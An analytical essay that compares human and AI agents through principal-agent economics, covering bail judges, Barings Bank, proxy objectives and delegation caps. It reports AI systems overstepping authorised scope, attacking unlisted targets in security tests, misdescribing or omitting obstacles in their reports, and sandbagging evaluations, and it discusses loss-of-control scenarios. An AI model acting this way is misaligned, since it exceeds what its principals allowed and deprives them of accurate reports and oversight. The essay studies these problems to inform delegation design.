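Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Kleinberg and colleagues can have an algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all 90 were actually released, the researchers know how many of the remaining 80 missed a court date and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The algorithm did better in such comparisons. The researchers also simulated a citywide policy, which cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates. These larger figures depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

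### Judges who overrule a risk score

An algorithm that beats judges working alone might still do better if a judge can correct it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but make the final decision. They compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a strict judge would seem to predict well only because people in jail can't miss court or get arrested for a new crime.

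To fill in the missing outcomes, they again relied on the near-random assignment of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 13 percent. Extending the trend suggests 14 percent for a judge who released them all, which is also the rate to expect if the algorithm released everyone with a score in that range. The method's accuracy depends on the extrapolation, but other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

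At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 percent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. These figures come from a working paper, and the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same 90–10 split.

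The better judges were hard to spot in advance. They resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been accused of a serious violent crime while on release. Removing discretion from every judge would therefore lose some good overrides, but an organisation that wanted to keep only those would have to measure each person's results.

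The 2.4 points don't cover the full agency cost. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, deliberately setting aside whether a judge jails too many people or too few. A judge may be too strict because the public will blame her for a crime by someone she released, but not for jailing a harmless person. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides evidence that such pressures matter. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others, and found that in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because she can point to it if something goes wrong.

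These studies are good evidence that algorithms predict better than most of the people who overrule them. They are weaker evidence about whose objective is closer to the principal's, because each study scores the person and the algorithm mainly on the outcome the algorithm helps to predict (time in the job or misconduct before trial). A manager who passed over a reliable but unpleasant applicant might score worse on time in the job and still have done what the owner wanted.

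### Limited power

The harm the hiring manager can do through favouritism is limited. If he fills 12 posts a year and a friend costs the firm $8,000 more than the best stranger, hiring only friends costs an extra $96,000 a year. His working hours limit how many people he can interview, and his job gives him no access to the firm's bank account. He also needs other people to process the contracts and work beside the new hires, and any of them may complain to the owner.

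ACFE's figures are broadly consistent with these limits.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

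Owners and executives took money about three times as fast as ordinary employees, and for about three times as long. This fits the idea that access limits losses, since senior people can reach more money and can more easily stop others from looking. People acting alone caused much smaller losses than groups of three or more, which suggests that the need for accomplices protects the employer, although groups may instead form mainly where there is more to steal. Larger groups were also not caught sooner, even though each extra member could talk.

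### Readable interests

A principal can often predict which way a human agent will lean from how he is paid, what he owns, which job he wants next and who his relatives are, without knowing anything about his character. A house seller who knows the commission rate knows that her agent's advice will lean towards a quick sale and never towards holding out too long, so she can get a second valuation or refuse to consider offers below a set price.

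The owner of the hiring firm has similar remedies. She can require the manager to disclose any friendship with an applicant and leave those cases to a colleague (recusal). Or she can cap the number of people he may hire on his own recommendation. Each remedy targets a particular bias, so it takes much less work than checking every decision. The manager also has to consider the risk of dismissal, legal liability and damage to his reputation.

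Disclosure works for self-interest, but less well for prejudice or poor judgement. A judge's salary would not reveal that she overreacts to the last violent case she heard. Angelova and colleagues needed court records, a survey and their own statistical method to find out which judges were adding noise. The firms in the hiring study had the same difficulty, because a manager who overrules the test may know something useful or may be wrong, and the firm can't tell which at the time. Disclosure also depends on the agent telling the truth or on someone else being able to check.

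### Barings Bank

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, collapsed in February 1995 because of trades by one employee, Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. He was supposed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Japanese exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which carries little risk because the two positions largely cancel out. He also made large one-way bets and hid the losses in account 88888, which the office had opened for correcting trading errors.

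The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the collapse and found that the hidden loss grew from £2 million at the end of 1992 to £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. When Barings failed eight weeks later, the loss had reached £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital. The Dutch group ING then bought the bank for £1.

Leeson's ordinary hours and middling rank did not limit the damage, because he traded with leverage. A futures contract gives the holder the gain or loss on a large quantity of shares in return for a small deposit. By the end, his contracts on the Nikkei index covered roughly $7 billion of Japanese shares. Leeson could double the bank's exposure with a few orders, whereas each bad choice by a hiring manager adds only one bad hire. About three quarters of the total loss came in those last eight weeks.

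The need for other people's cooperation should still have stopped him. He couldn't pay the deposits himself, so London had to keep sending money, eventually hundreds of millions of pounds. But Leeson also ran the office that settled and recorded the trades, and its reports gave London a false account of what the money was for. His colleagues cooperated without knowing what they were helping him to do. The bank's own auditors had warned in 1994 that one person should not control both the trading and the records, and management had not separated them. (This part of the story is less unusual. In ACFE's survey, 19 percent of cases involved fraudulent transactions that the culprit had created in the accounting system.)

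Leeson's managers could have predicted some of his interests more easily than others. His bonus depended on the profits he reported, and Barings proposed to pay him £450,000 for 1994, so they could have predicted that he would gain from taking risks with the bank's money. Once he had lost some of that money, he had a stronger interest in hiding the loss and winning it back, but only someone who already knew about account 88888 could have seen that.

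The limits on a human agent therefore depend at least as much on his post as on his being human. They are strong for a manager who fills a dozen jobs a year and whose hires everyone can see, but weak for anyone who can both commit the firm's capital and write the report on what he did with it. In such a post, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a loss like Leeson's adds £827,000 a year to the human agent's expected cost, and that figure is too low for a principal whom the loss would bankrupt. An owner who compares an AI system with a person in that position should include this cost on the human side and ask how much of the danger she could remove by limiting the size of his trades and having someone else keep the records.

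## How an AI agent's objective departs from the principal's

Barings could have worked out some of Leeson's interests from his bonus, but an AI system has no bonus. Its objective emerges from several steps, each of which can lose part of what the principal wanted. First, the principal or a developer writes down or rewards some version of what the principal wants. Training then turns that version into a tendency to choose in certain ways. Finally, the system makes choices in situations that nobody considered beforehand.

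The hiring system built to select applicants who will stay two years has a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the owner wants but omits part of it. The vendor chose that target because the owner has no reliable measure of good work. In the firm's records, people who lived nearby tended to stay longer, so the trained system favours applicants with short commutes. When the firm later lets its staff work from home, distance no longer affects who stays, but the system keeps rejecting people who live far away.

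AI researchers have separate names for these faults. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot*, outer alignment is whether the stated objective matches the true one, and inner alignment is whether the system's behaviour matches the stated objective.

The two-year target has the first problem, and the rule about commuting has the second. According to *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), even an accurate objective can produce badly misaligned results when the system has a complex enough set of actions to choose from. The owner loses a good applicant either way, but the two problems need different fixes. A better target might not remove the rule about commuting, and testing the system on remote jobs would not make the target include good work.

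### Stating a preference and showing it

People often struggle to say what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

To measure the problem, Ellis and Huang asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent received a participant's instructions, and another received the participant's 13 choices. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, which showed how often each agent's choices matched theirs. Participants' bonuses depended partly on the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write good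 instructions.

The agent given participants' past choices matched 74 percent of their new ones, and the agent given their instructions matched 71 percent. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. The instructions could have been better, since prompts that an AI wrote in the participants' place did about as well as the full set of choices. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they picked the more accurate one only about half the time.

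The difference of three percentage points is small, but both agents disagreed with their principals on more than a quarter of the choices, even though the task was simple and the agents had no stake in it. Some of that disagreement may reflect people choosing inconsistently, which no agent could match. The owner of the hiring firm would also have trouble using past choices as a guide, because the choices on file are the manager's, and a system that learned from them could learn to favour his friends.

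### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a developer gives an AI system with a contract between a principal and a human agent. Both leave things out. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything and courts can't enforce terms about things that nobody can verify.

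Developers face similar limits. They fail to think of side effects, or they know what they want but don't know how to train a system to do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

An example from earlier work on AI accidents, a job moving boxes across a room, illustrates the difference between human and artificial agents. Developers train a robot in an empty room and reward it for each box it moves. If a vase of water later stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker on the same terms walks round it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

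Implied terms protect the owner better against things she forgot to mention than against things the manager wants. If her only instruction is to hire people who will stay, he will still turn away an applicant who threatens the receptionist. But he may favour his friends even though he knows he shouldn't.

The robot in the example knew nothing about human norms. Current language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can usually explain why one should not break a vase, so the bigger problem now is whether they apply the norm. A simple rule against disturbing anything would not be enough because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain equipment that a hospital urgently needs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats how an agent handles such gaps, including when it should stop and ask a person, as a design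 choice.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. For years it had the wrong target, because the developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to compare how sick patients with the same score were. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for a care programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

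The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When they worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84 percent.

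Checking the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because the algorithm accurately predicted the wrong thing. If the hospital wanted the programme to help the sickest patients, the hospital itself lost out by mistakenly giving places to healthier people, but if it cared only about spending, most of the harm fell on the patients the algorithm passed over.

### What training adds

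A principal can state her objective correctly and still get a worse system by training on it than by applying it after training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Misaligned by Design* with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1 percent. An engineer can build those priorities into the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Or she can train the model without them and apply the 1 percent rule to its estimates afterwards.

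Building in the 99-to-1 weights gave worse results than the other method, even when Autor and colleagues scored both with those weights, although building them in seems the better way to align the model. The results were worse at every stage of training and in all five runs. They found the same pattern in a second task, classifying everyday images.

The reason is that the loss function affects what the model learns as well as how it decides. If a patient's true risk is q, the weighted formula rewards the model for reporting

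99q/(99q + 1 − q).

A patient with a 10 percent risk should then get a score of about 92 percent, and a patient with a 50 percent risk a score of 99 percent. These scores are so close that the model gains little from learning to tell the patients apart. For the owner, this fault reduces S, the value of the agent's skill, rather than adding to L, the loss from divergent choices. It is also easy to fix once somebody knows about it.

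Training on one task can also affect behaviour in very different situations. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who gave a language model further training on writing insecure code. The model then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before this training. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

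### Acting beyond what the principal authorised

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

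The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A reward for finishing tasks could produce this problem if it did not depend on whether the agent had permission, but this is a guess, as OpenAI had not found the cause when it cancelled the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

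Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much a model's tendency to overstep its limits can depend on the situation. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 percent of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

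AISI ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of the behaviour. Even so, some of the behaviour closely resembles that of an agent whose contract lacks an implied term. In some runs the instructions ruled out any target not on a list, and the model attacked unlisted targets anyway. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden, though a human contractor would probably lose the job for giving the second excuse.

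OpenAI launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A principal who relied on a report with such omissions would think the job had gone better than it had.

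### How an omission can leave the principal below her starting point

An incomplete objective doesn't always hurt the principal. A system that selects for people who will stay could still improve on the manager's hires. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when continued optimisation must eventually make the principal worse off.

In this model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 restricts which combinations s are possible. The AI system receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The system raises its proxy score as close to the maximum as possible, or without limit if there is no maximum. In the basic version, the principal can't intervene.

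A two-attribute example shows what happens. Let x measure how long the firm's hires stay and y how well they work. With invented numbers, the yearly value of the firm's hiring to the owner is

V = $100,000 − $10,000 × (2^(−x) + 2^(−y)), with x + y ≤ 4.

Each extra point of x halves the cost of people leaving, and each lost point of y doubles the cost of poor work. The limit of 4 reflects the pool of applicants, in which many of the people most likely to stay are those nobody else would hire, so selecting harder for people who will stay means accepting worse work. The manager chose good workers and paid little attention to how long they stayed, which put the firm at x = 0 and y = 4, while the AI system raises x and ignores y.

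| Staying (x) | Quality of work (y) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the manager's hires) | 4 | $89,400 |
| 1 | 3 | $93,800 |
| 2 | 2 | $95,000 |
| 4 | 0 | $89,400 |
| 5 | −1 | $79,700 |
| 6 | −2 | $59,800 |
| 8 | −4 | −$60,000 |

At first the system improves on the manager, because the firm had been losing people too quickly. The gain peaks at $5,600 and disappears by x = 4, although the system's own score rises at every step. Beyond that point the AI's picks are worth less to the owner than the biased manager's, which is another way of reaching the reversal condition.

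The general proof follows the same reasoning. For any utility level u that the principal would accept, there is a state with the highest proxy score among those that give her at least u. From that state, the system can still raise its score by moving a little from an omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts. Any state with a higher score gives her less than u, so a system that gets close enough to the highest possible score must leave her with less than u. In the example, no state with x above 4 gives the owner as much as she had at the start.

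Two conditions have to hold for the incomplete objective to leave the principal worse off. First, the states that are both possible and acceptable must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. This is true when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less to the principal than the one before. If V were 2x + y, every point moved from y to x would benefit the owner, and the incomplete objective would do no harm. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the owner enforced a minimum standard of work at y = 0, the system would have to stop at x = 4, and she would end up where she began.

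Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also applied the model to a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two they included in the proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The theorem doesn't show how soon the decline begins, or that any real system optimises hard enough to reach it. A hiring system that could raise x only to 2 would be worth buying, but a more capable system with the same objective could ruin the firm. A successful trial of the weaker system would therefore be poor evidence about the stronger one.

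The mathematics could also describe a human agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe earlier economic work on a garage that paid mechanics for each completed repair, which led the mechanics to mislead customers about what needed repairing. Economists concluded that when some important tasks can't be measured, it can be better to reward the measurable ones less strongly or not at all, for example by paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that propose a similar remedy for AI, which is to limit how hard the system optimises.

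One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to stop the system from changing the attributes its objective omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the developer has to protect things she may not have thought of. In the hiring example, the system could also achieve nothing, because the firm has already reached the limit of its applicant pool.

The other remedy is for the principal to keep revising the objective. The owner would let the system raise x as long as staying matters more to her than the work she gives up, and stop it at x = 2. This works if the system changes things slowly compared with how often she reviews it, and if it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its target requires. If the second condition fails, the system could destroy much value for a tiny gain in its score, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

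### Whether more capable agents cost more

In the hiring example, the owner loses more as the system gets better at pursuing its target. Economists have studied agents for decades and have not found that smarter agents are generally worse for their principals. This led to a dispute about what economists' models imply for AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects machine learning to make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. In his scenario, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Some AI systems would also come to seek influence, and people would gradually lose control over the direction of society.

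In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this doesn't fit the research on agency. When the principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than the minimum needed to hire it. Economists call the extra income an agency rent. Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent becomes twice as productive, the principal may lose twice as much compared with a perfect agent, but she also gains twice as much overall. In the owner's account, doubling S, L and M doubles N.

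He adds that agents in standard models are already perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, and that the rents and losses in these models are typically modest. Agency problems get worse when more information is hidden or outcomes are noisier, but he knows of no finding that they get worse because the agent is smarter. A twelve-year-old king or queen, he argues, would not obviously be better off choosing less capable ministers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

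Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who reviewed the same literature, replied that it has little bearing on these scenarios. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. Ordinary rents would be enough for AI systems to accumulate wealth and influence, and most of the harm would come later, when they used that influence outside their assigned work. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal. A model of whether she worked hard for her wages would not include the principal's loss.

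An AI system could cause a sudden accident by taking a catastrophic action that its principal had not foreseen. Almost all agency models rule this out because they assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Even a perfectly rational agent in such a model can only pick the best of these known actions, and greater intelligence can't add new ones.

The models also rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched widely and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers with such a principal. Hanson gives the example of a child monarch, but it rests on intuition rather than a model, and Carlier and Davidson point out that guards have sometimes killed the rulers they protected. They also call the models brittle because small changes in the assumptions can change the result. A modest loss in one setting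 is therefore weak evidence about another.

Hanson answered that the same complaint about unrealistic assumptions could apply to any area of theory. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much in ordinary life. In his view, critics should therefore either argue that AI involves a very different kind or degree of unawareness, or produce a model of it, which would be a useful contribution. Carlier and Davidson accept that the accident scenario requires far more unawareness than ordinary cases do, and that this counts against it to some extent. But they think such unawareness would follow naturally from a sudden, very large gap in intelligence. They doubt that a new model would help, because its result would follow almost directly from whatever actions the modeller chose to include.

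Hanson's argument gives the owner good reason not to treat intelligence as a danger in itself. If she knows what the hiring system can do and can enforce limits on it, a more capable system need not cause her disproportionately larger losses. Carlier and Davidson show that she can't take reassurance from the modest losses in standard models if a system might find options she hasn't thought of, though they don't show that any particular system will. Christiano's scenario adds a loss that her account would leave out, because N could be positive for every task she delegates while the systems' influence grows. She could probably list most of the ways a system that only sends job offers might harm the firm, but she would find that much harder if the system also had access to the firm's email and bank account.

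## Unknown alignment and the range of actions open to the agent

The principal often can't be sure what an AI system's objective is, but she can usually decide what the system has access to. Economists study how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more than she does and may want something different, a problem they call optimal delegation.

### Limits instead of pay

In *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal can't commit to payments that depend on the agent's decision. She can only fix a set of permitted decisions and let him pick the one he likes best. A larger set lets him make more use of what he knows, but it also gives him more room to act on his bias.

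Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, gives the example of a speed limit. A driver knows the weather, the traffic and her own skill, but the government does not. A limit restrains reckless drivers, but it also slows safe drivers on an empty road. If the only danger is that people drive too fast, the government needs no minimum speed. Armstrong proves that the less reliable an agent is, the less discretion the principal should give it.

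Permissions for AI systems can work in the same way. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats a user's decision about how much of a computer an AI system may control as choosing which actions to permit. Limits are especially useful for an AI hiring system because a bonus has no effect on it.

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), he proved that the best set of permitted actions is an interval, with no gaps, when every situation within a range is equally likely, losses grow with the square of the error, and the agent's bias is constant. Alonso and Matouschek found more general conditions for an interval to be best, which hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. If the agent always leans upwards, the interval needs only an upper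 limit.

### How many temporary workers to hire

The following example is invented. The manager's part uses Holmström's three assumptions, but the AI system's part does not come from any of these papers.

Each month the firm needs between 0 and 100 temporary workers, with every number equally likely. Let θ be the number needed and a the number hired, both in hundreds, so θ lies between 0 and 1. The owner's loss is (a − θ)². Her loss is 0.04 if the firm hires 20 workers too many or too few, and 0.16 if it is off by 40. The manager and the AI system both know θ each month, but the owner does not.

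If she decides alone, her best choice is to hire 50 people every month. Her average loss is the average of (0.5 − θ)² over all values of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The manager likes running a large team and always hires 20 more people than the work requires. His bias b is 0.2, so the principal loses b² = 0.04 every month when he decides. She would lose more than twice as much by deciding alone, so she should delegate to him even though she knows he exaggerates.

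She can do better still with a cap. Under a cap of c, the manager hires θ + b when that is below c, and c otherwise. Her average loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the quieter months, when the cap makes no difference, and the rest covers the busier ones. The total is smallest at c = 1 − b, which here is 0.8, or 80 workers. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.029.

Ball and Gao give a condition that explains this result. The best cap is the number the owner would choose herself if she knew only that the manager had reached the cap. A cap of 80 meets this condition because he reaches it whenever the firm needs more than 60 people, and in those months the firm needs 80 on average. A more biased manager should have a lower cap. At b = 0.5 the cap would be 50, and he would hire 50 people every month, just as the owner would without him.

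### An AI system that may or may not be aligned

The owner knows the size of the manager's bias, but she doesn't know whether the AI system is biased. Suppose that with probability 1 − p the system is aligned and hires exactly as many people as the firm needs. With probability p it is misaligned and hires as many as it can, perhaps because its training rewarded it for filling posts.

With a cap of c, an aligned system falls short only when the firm needs more than c, and its average loss is (1 − c)³/3. A misaligned system always hires c, and its average loss is [c³ + (1 − c)³]/3. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

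[(1 − c)³ + pc³]/3.

A slightly higher cap helps in the busiest months but lets a misaligned system hire more people in every month. The two effects balance when (1 − c)² = pc², so the best cap and the resulting loss are

c = 1/(1 + √p), loss = p/[3(1 + √p)²].

If p is 0.0625, the best cap is 80 workers, the same as for the manager, and the loss is about 0.013, less than half the loss with the manager. If the owner is certain that the system is misaligned, the best cap is 50 and the loss is 1/12. So as long as she can enforce the best cap, using the AI system never leaves her worse off than deciding alone, however high p is.

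Her loss with the capped manager is smaller, at 0.029. Setting the two losses equal gives √p/(1 + √p) ≈ 0.297, so √p is about 0.42 and p is about 0.18. If the chance of misalignment is higher than that, the manager is the better choice.

Now suppose the owner can't hold the system to a cap, but the local employment agency can supply only 100 workers. An aligned system then makes no errors, while a misaligned one hires all 100 every month and loses 1/3 on average. The expected loss is p/3, which equals the capped manager's 0.029 when p is about 0.09.

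If the system can also use the firm's bank account, it might be able to hire 300 people from agencies across the country. The average of (3 − θ)² is 19/3, or about 6.33, which is 76 times what the owner loses by deciding alone. The threshold for p falls to 0.029/6.33, or about 0.005. She should keep the manager unless she is at least 99.5 percent sure that the system is aligned.

The table gives the chance of misalignment above which each alternative is better for the owner than the AI system.

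| What limits the AI system | Manager capped at 80 | Manager without a cap | Owner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best enforceable cap | 18% | 28% | Never better |
| Supply of 100 workers | 9% | 12% | 25% |
| Supply of 300 workers | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The system has the same objective in every row, and only its range of actions changes. If the highest action it can take is A ≥ 1, the principal's average loss from a misaligned system is A² − A + 1/3. At A = 10, the threshold against the capped manager is about 1 in 3,000.

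These thresholds depend on how quickly the harm grows with the size of the error. If the owner's loss equaled the size of the error instead of its square, the best cap for the manager would still be 80, and her loss from using him would be 0.16. The threshold for a system without a cap would then fall from 32 percent to 6.4 percent as its reach grew from 100 workers to 300. Under squared losses, it falls from 9 percent to 0.5 percent. A wide reach is therefore most dangerous where large errors do disproportionate harm, for example because they could bankrupt the firm.

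The example also assumes that the owner knows which way a misaligned system would err. If the system were equally likely to hire as many people as possible or as few as possible, she would need a minimum as well as a cap, and the threshold against the capped manager would fall from 18 percent to about 14 percent. Laussel and Long (2019) reach a similar conclusion about politicians whose preferences voters don't know in advance. The best constitution in their model sets a minimum and a cap on policy, and leaves more room between them when future circumstances are harder to predict.

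### Caps that fail

A cap protects the owner only if the system can't bypass it. The system could ignore an instruction to hire no more than 80 people, just as some models in the cybersecurity tests attacked targets that their instructions had ruled out. But if the employment agency refuses to supply more than 80 people, the limit doesn't depend on the system's objective.

Even a small chance that the cap fails can change the comparison. Suppose the system has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If the cap always holds, the owner's expected loss is about 0.011, much lower than with the manager. If a misaligned system can evade the cap one time in ten and then hire 300 people, her expected loss rises to about 0.042, which is higher than with even an uncapped manager.

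The same calculation applies to people. Barings, for example, failed to hold Nick Leeson to the low-risk trades he was supposed to make. If the manager has a probability q of also hiring 300 people, the AI system is the better choice only if its chance of misalignment is less than q plus about half a percentage point. An owner filling a post with this much freedom to act should therefore pay less attention to the manager's ordinary favouritism than to which agent is more likely to cause a disaster.

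### An agent who has to find out what is needed

Both agents in the example know θ without effort. A human agent often has to work to learn it, and a tight cap gives him less reason to do so because he can make less use of what he learns. Ball and Gao study this case and find that the best set of permitted actions can exclude some in the middle.

In the hiring firm, a manager who hadn't checked how much work was coming in would want 70 people, 20 more than the average need of 50. Suppose the owner forbids every number between 60 and 80. A manager who hasn't checked then has to settle for 60 or 80, so he has more reason to find out what the firm needs. The rule also hurts the owner in some months, when it stops a well-informed manager from choosing a number that would have suited them both.

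Ball and Gao find that, under some conditions, the principal is better off with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. An unbiased manager who had learned nothing would want 50 people, which is also the owner's favourite number when she knows nothing. To make ignorance unpleasant for him, she would have to forbid the choice that suits her best. With a slightly biased manager, she can instead forbid the numbers around his favourite, which differs from hers. This is another reason why an owner doesn't always gain by replacing a slightly biased manager with an unbiased agent.

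Setting a cap also requires some idea of how often each situation arises. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops this requirement. Its principal has no reliable estimate of which situations to expect, so she chooses the rule that minimises her largest possible regret. The best rule is to draw the permitted set of actions at random and let the agent choose from it.

### Asking the agent how much freedom it should have

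The owner might want to give an aligned system a loose cap and a misaligned one a tight cap, but can't learn which kind it has by asking, because both would say whatever brought the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues ask when a principal can do better by testing the system first.

In their version, the principal knows neither the system's bias nor its capability, and the loss is again the square of the error. A system can hide an ability by performing badly in an evaluation, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. If more capable systems are less biased, the principal can reserve the loosest limits for systems that do well in the evaluation. More capable systems then have no reason to sandbag, and the weaker, more biased ones can't match their results. She does as well as if she had known each system's bias and capability.

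The method fails if more capable systems are more biased, because the principal would want to put tighter limits on systems that perform well, and capable systems would then gain by performing badly. Bergemann and colleagues show that in this case she can do no better than to set the same limits for every system. They also find that reducing a system's average bias benefits the principal more when she is surer of the size of that bias.

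In the hiring firm, the decision depends on p, which the owner would have to estimate from tests that a misaligned system might pass. Probably no test could reliably distinguish a p of 0.004 from a p of 0.006, although that difference would determine who should have access to the bank account. The owner can probably find out more easily whether the bank will block a large transfer.

### Limiting what the AI system knows

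A cap works for decisions that can be ordered from small to large. The choice between two applicants has no such order, so the owner needs another kind of limit. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a limit on information. A designer decides which facts about patients to reveal to an AI system that may be aligned or trying to do harm. The designer keeps the final decision about treatment but bases it on what the AI reports.

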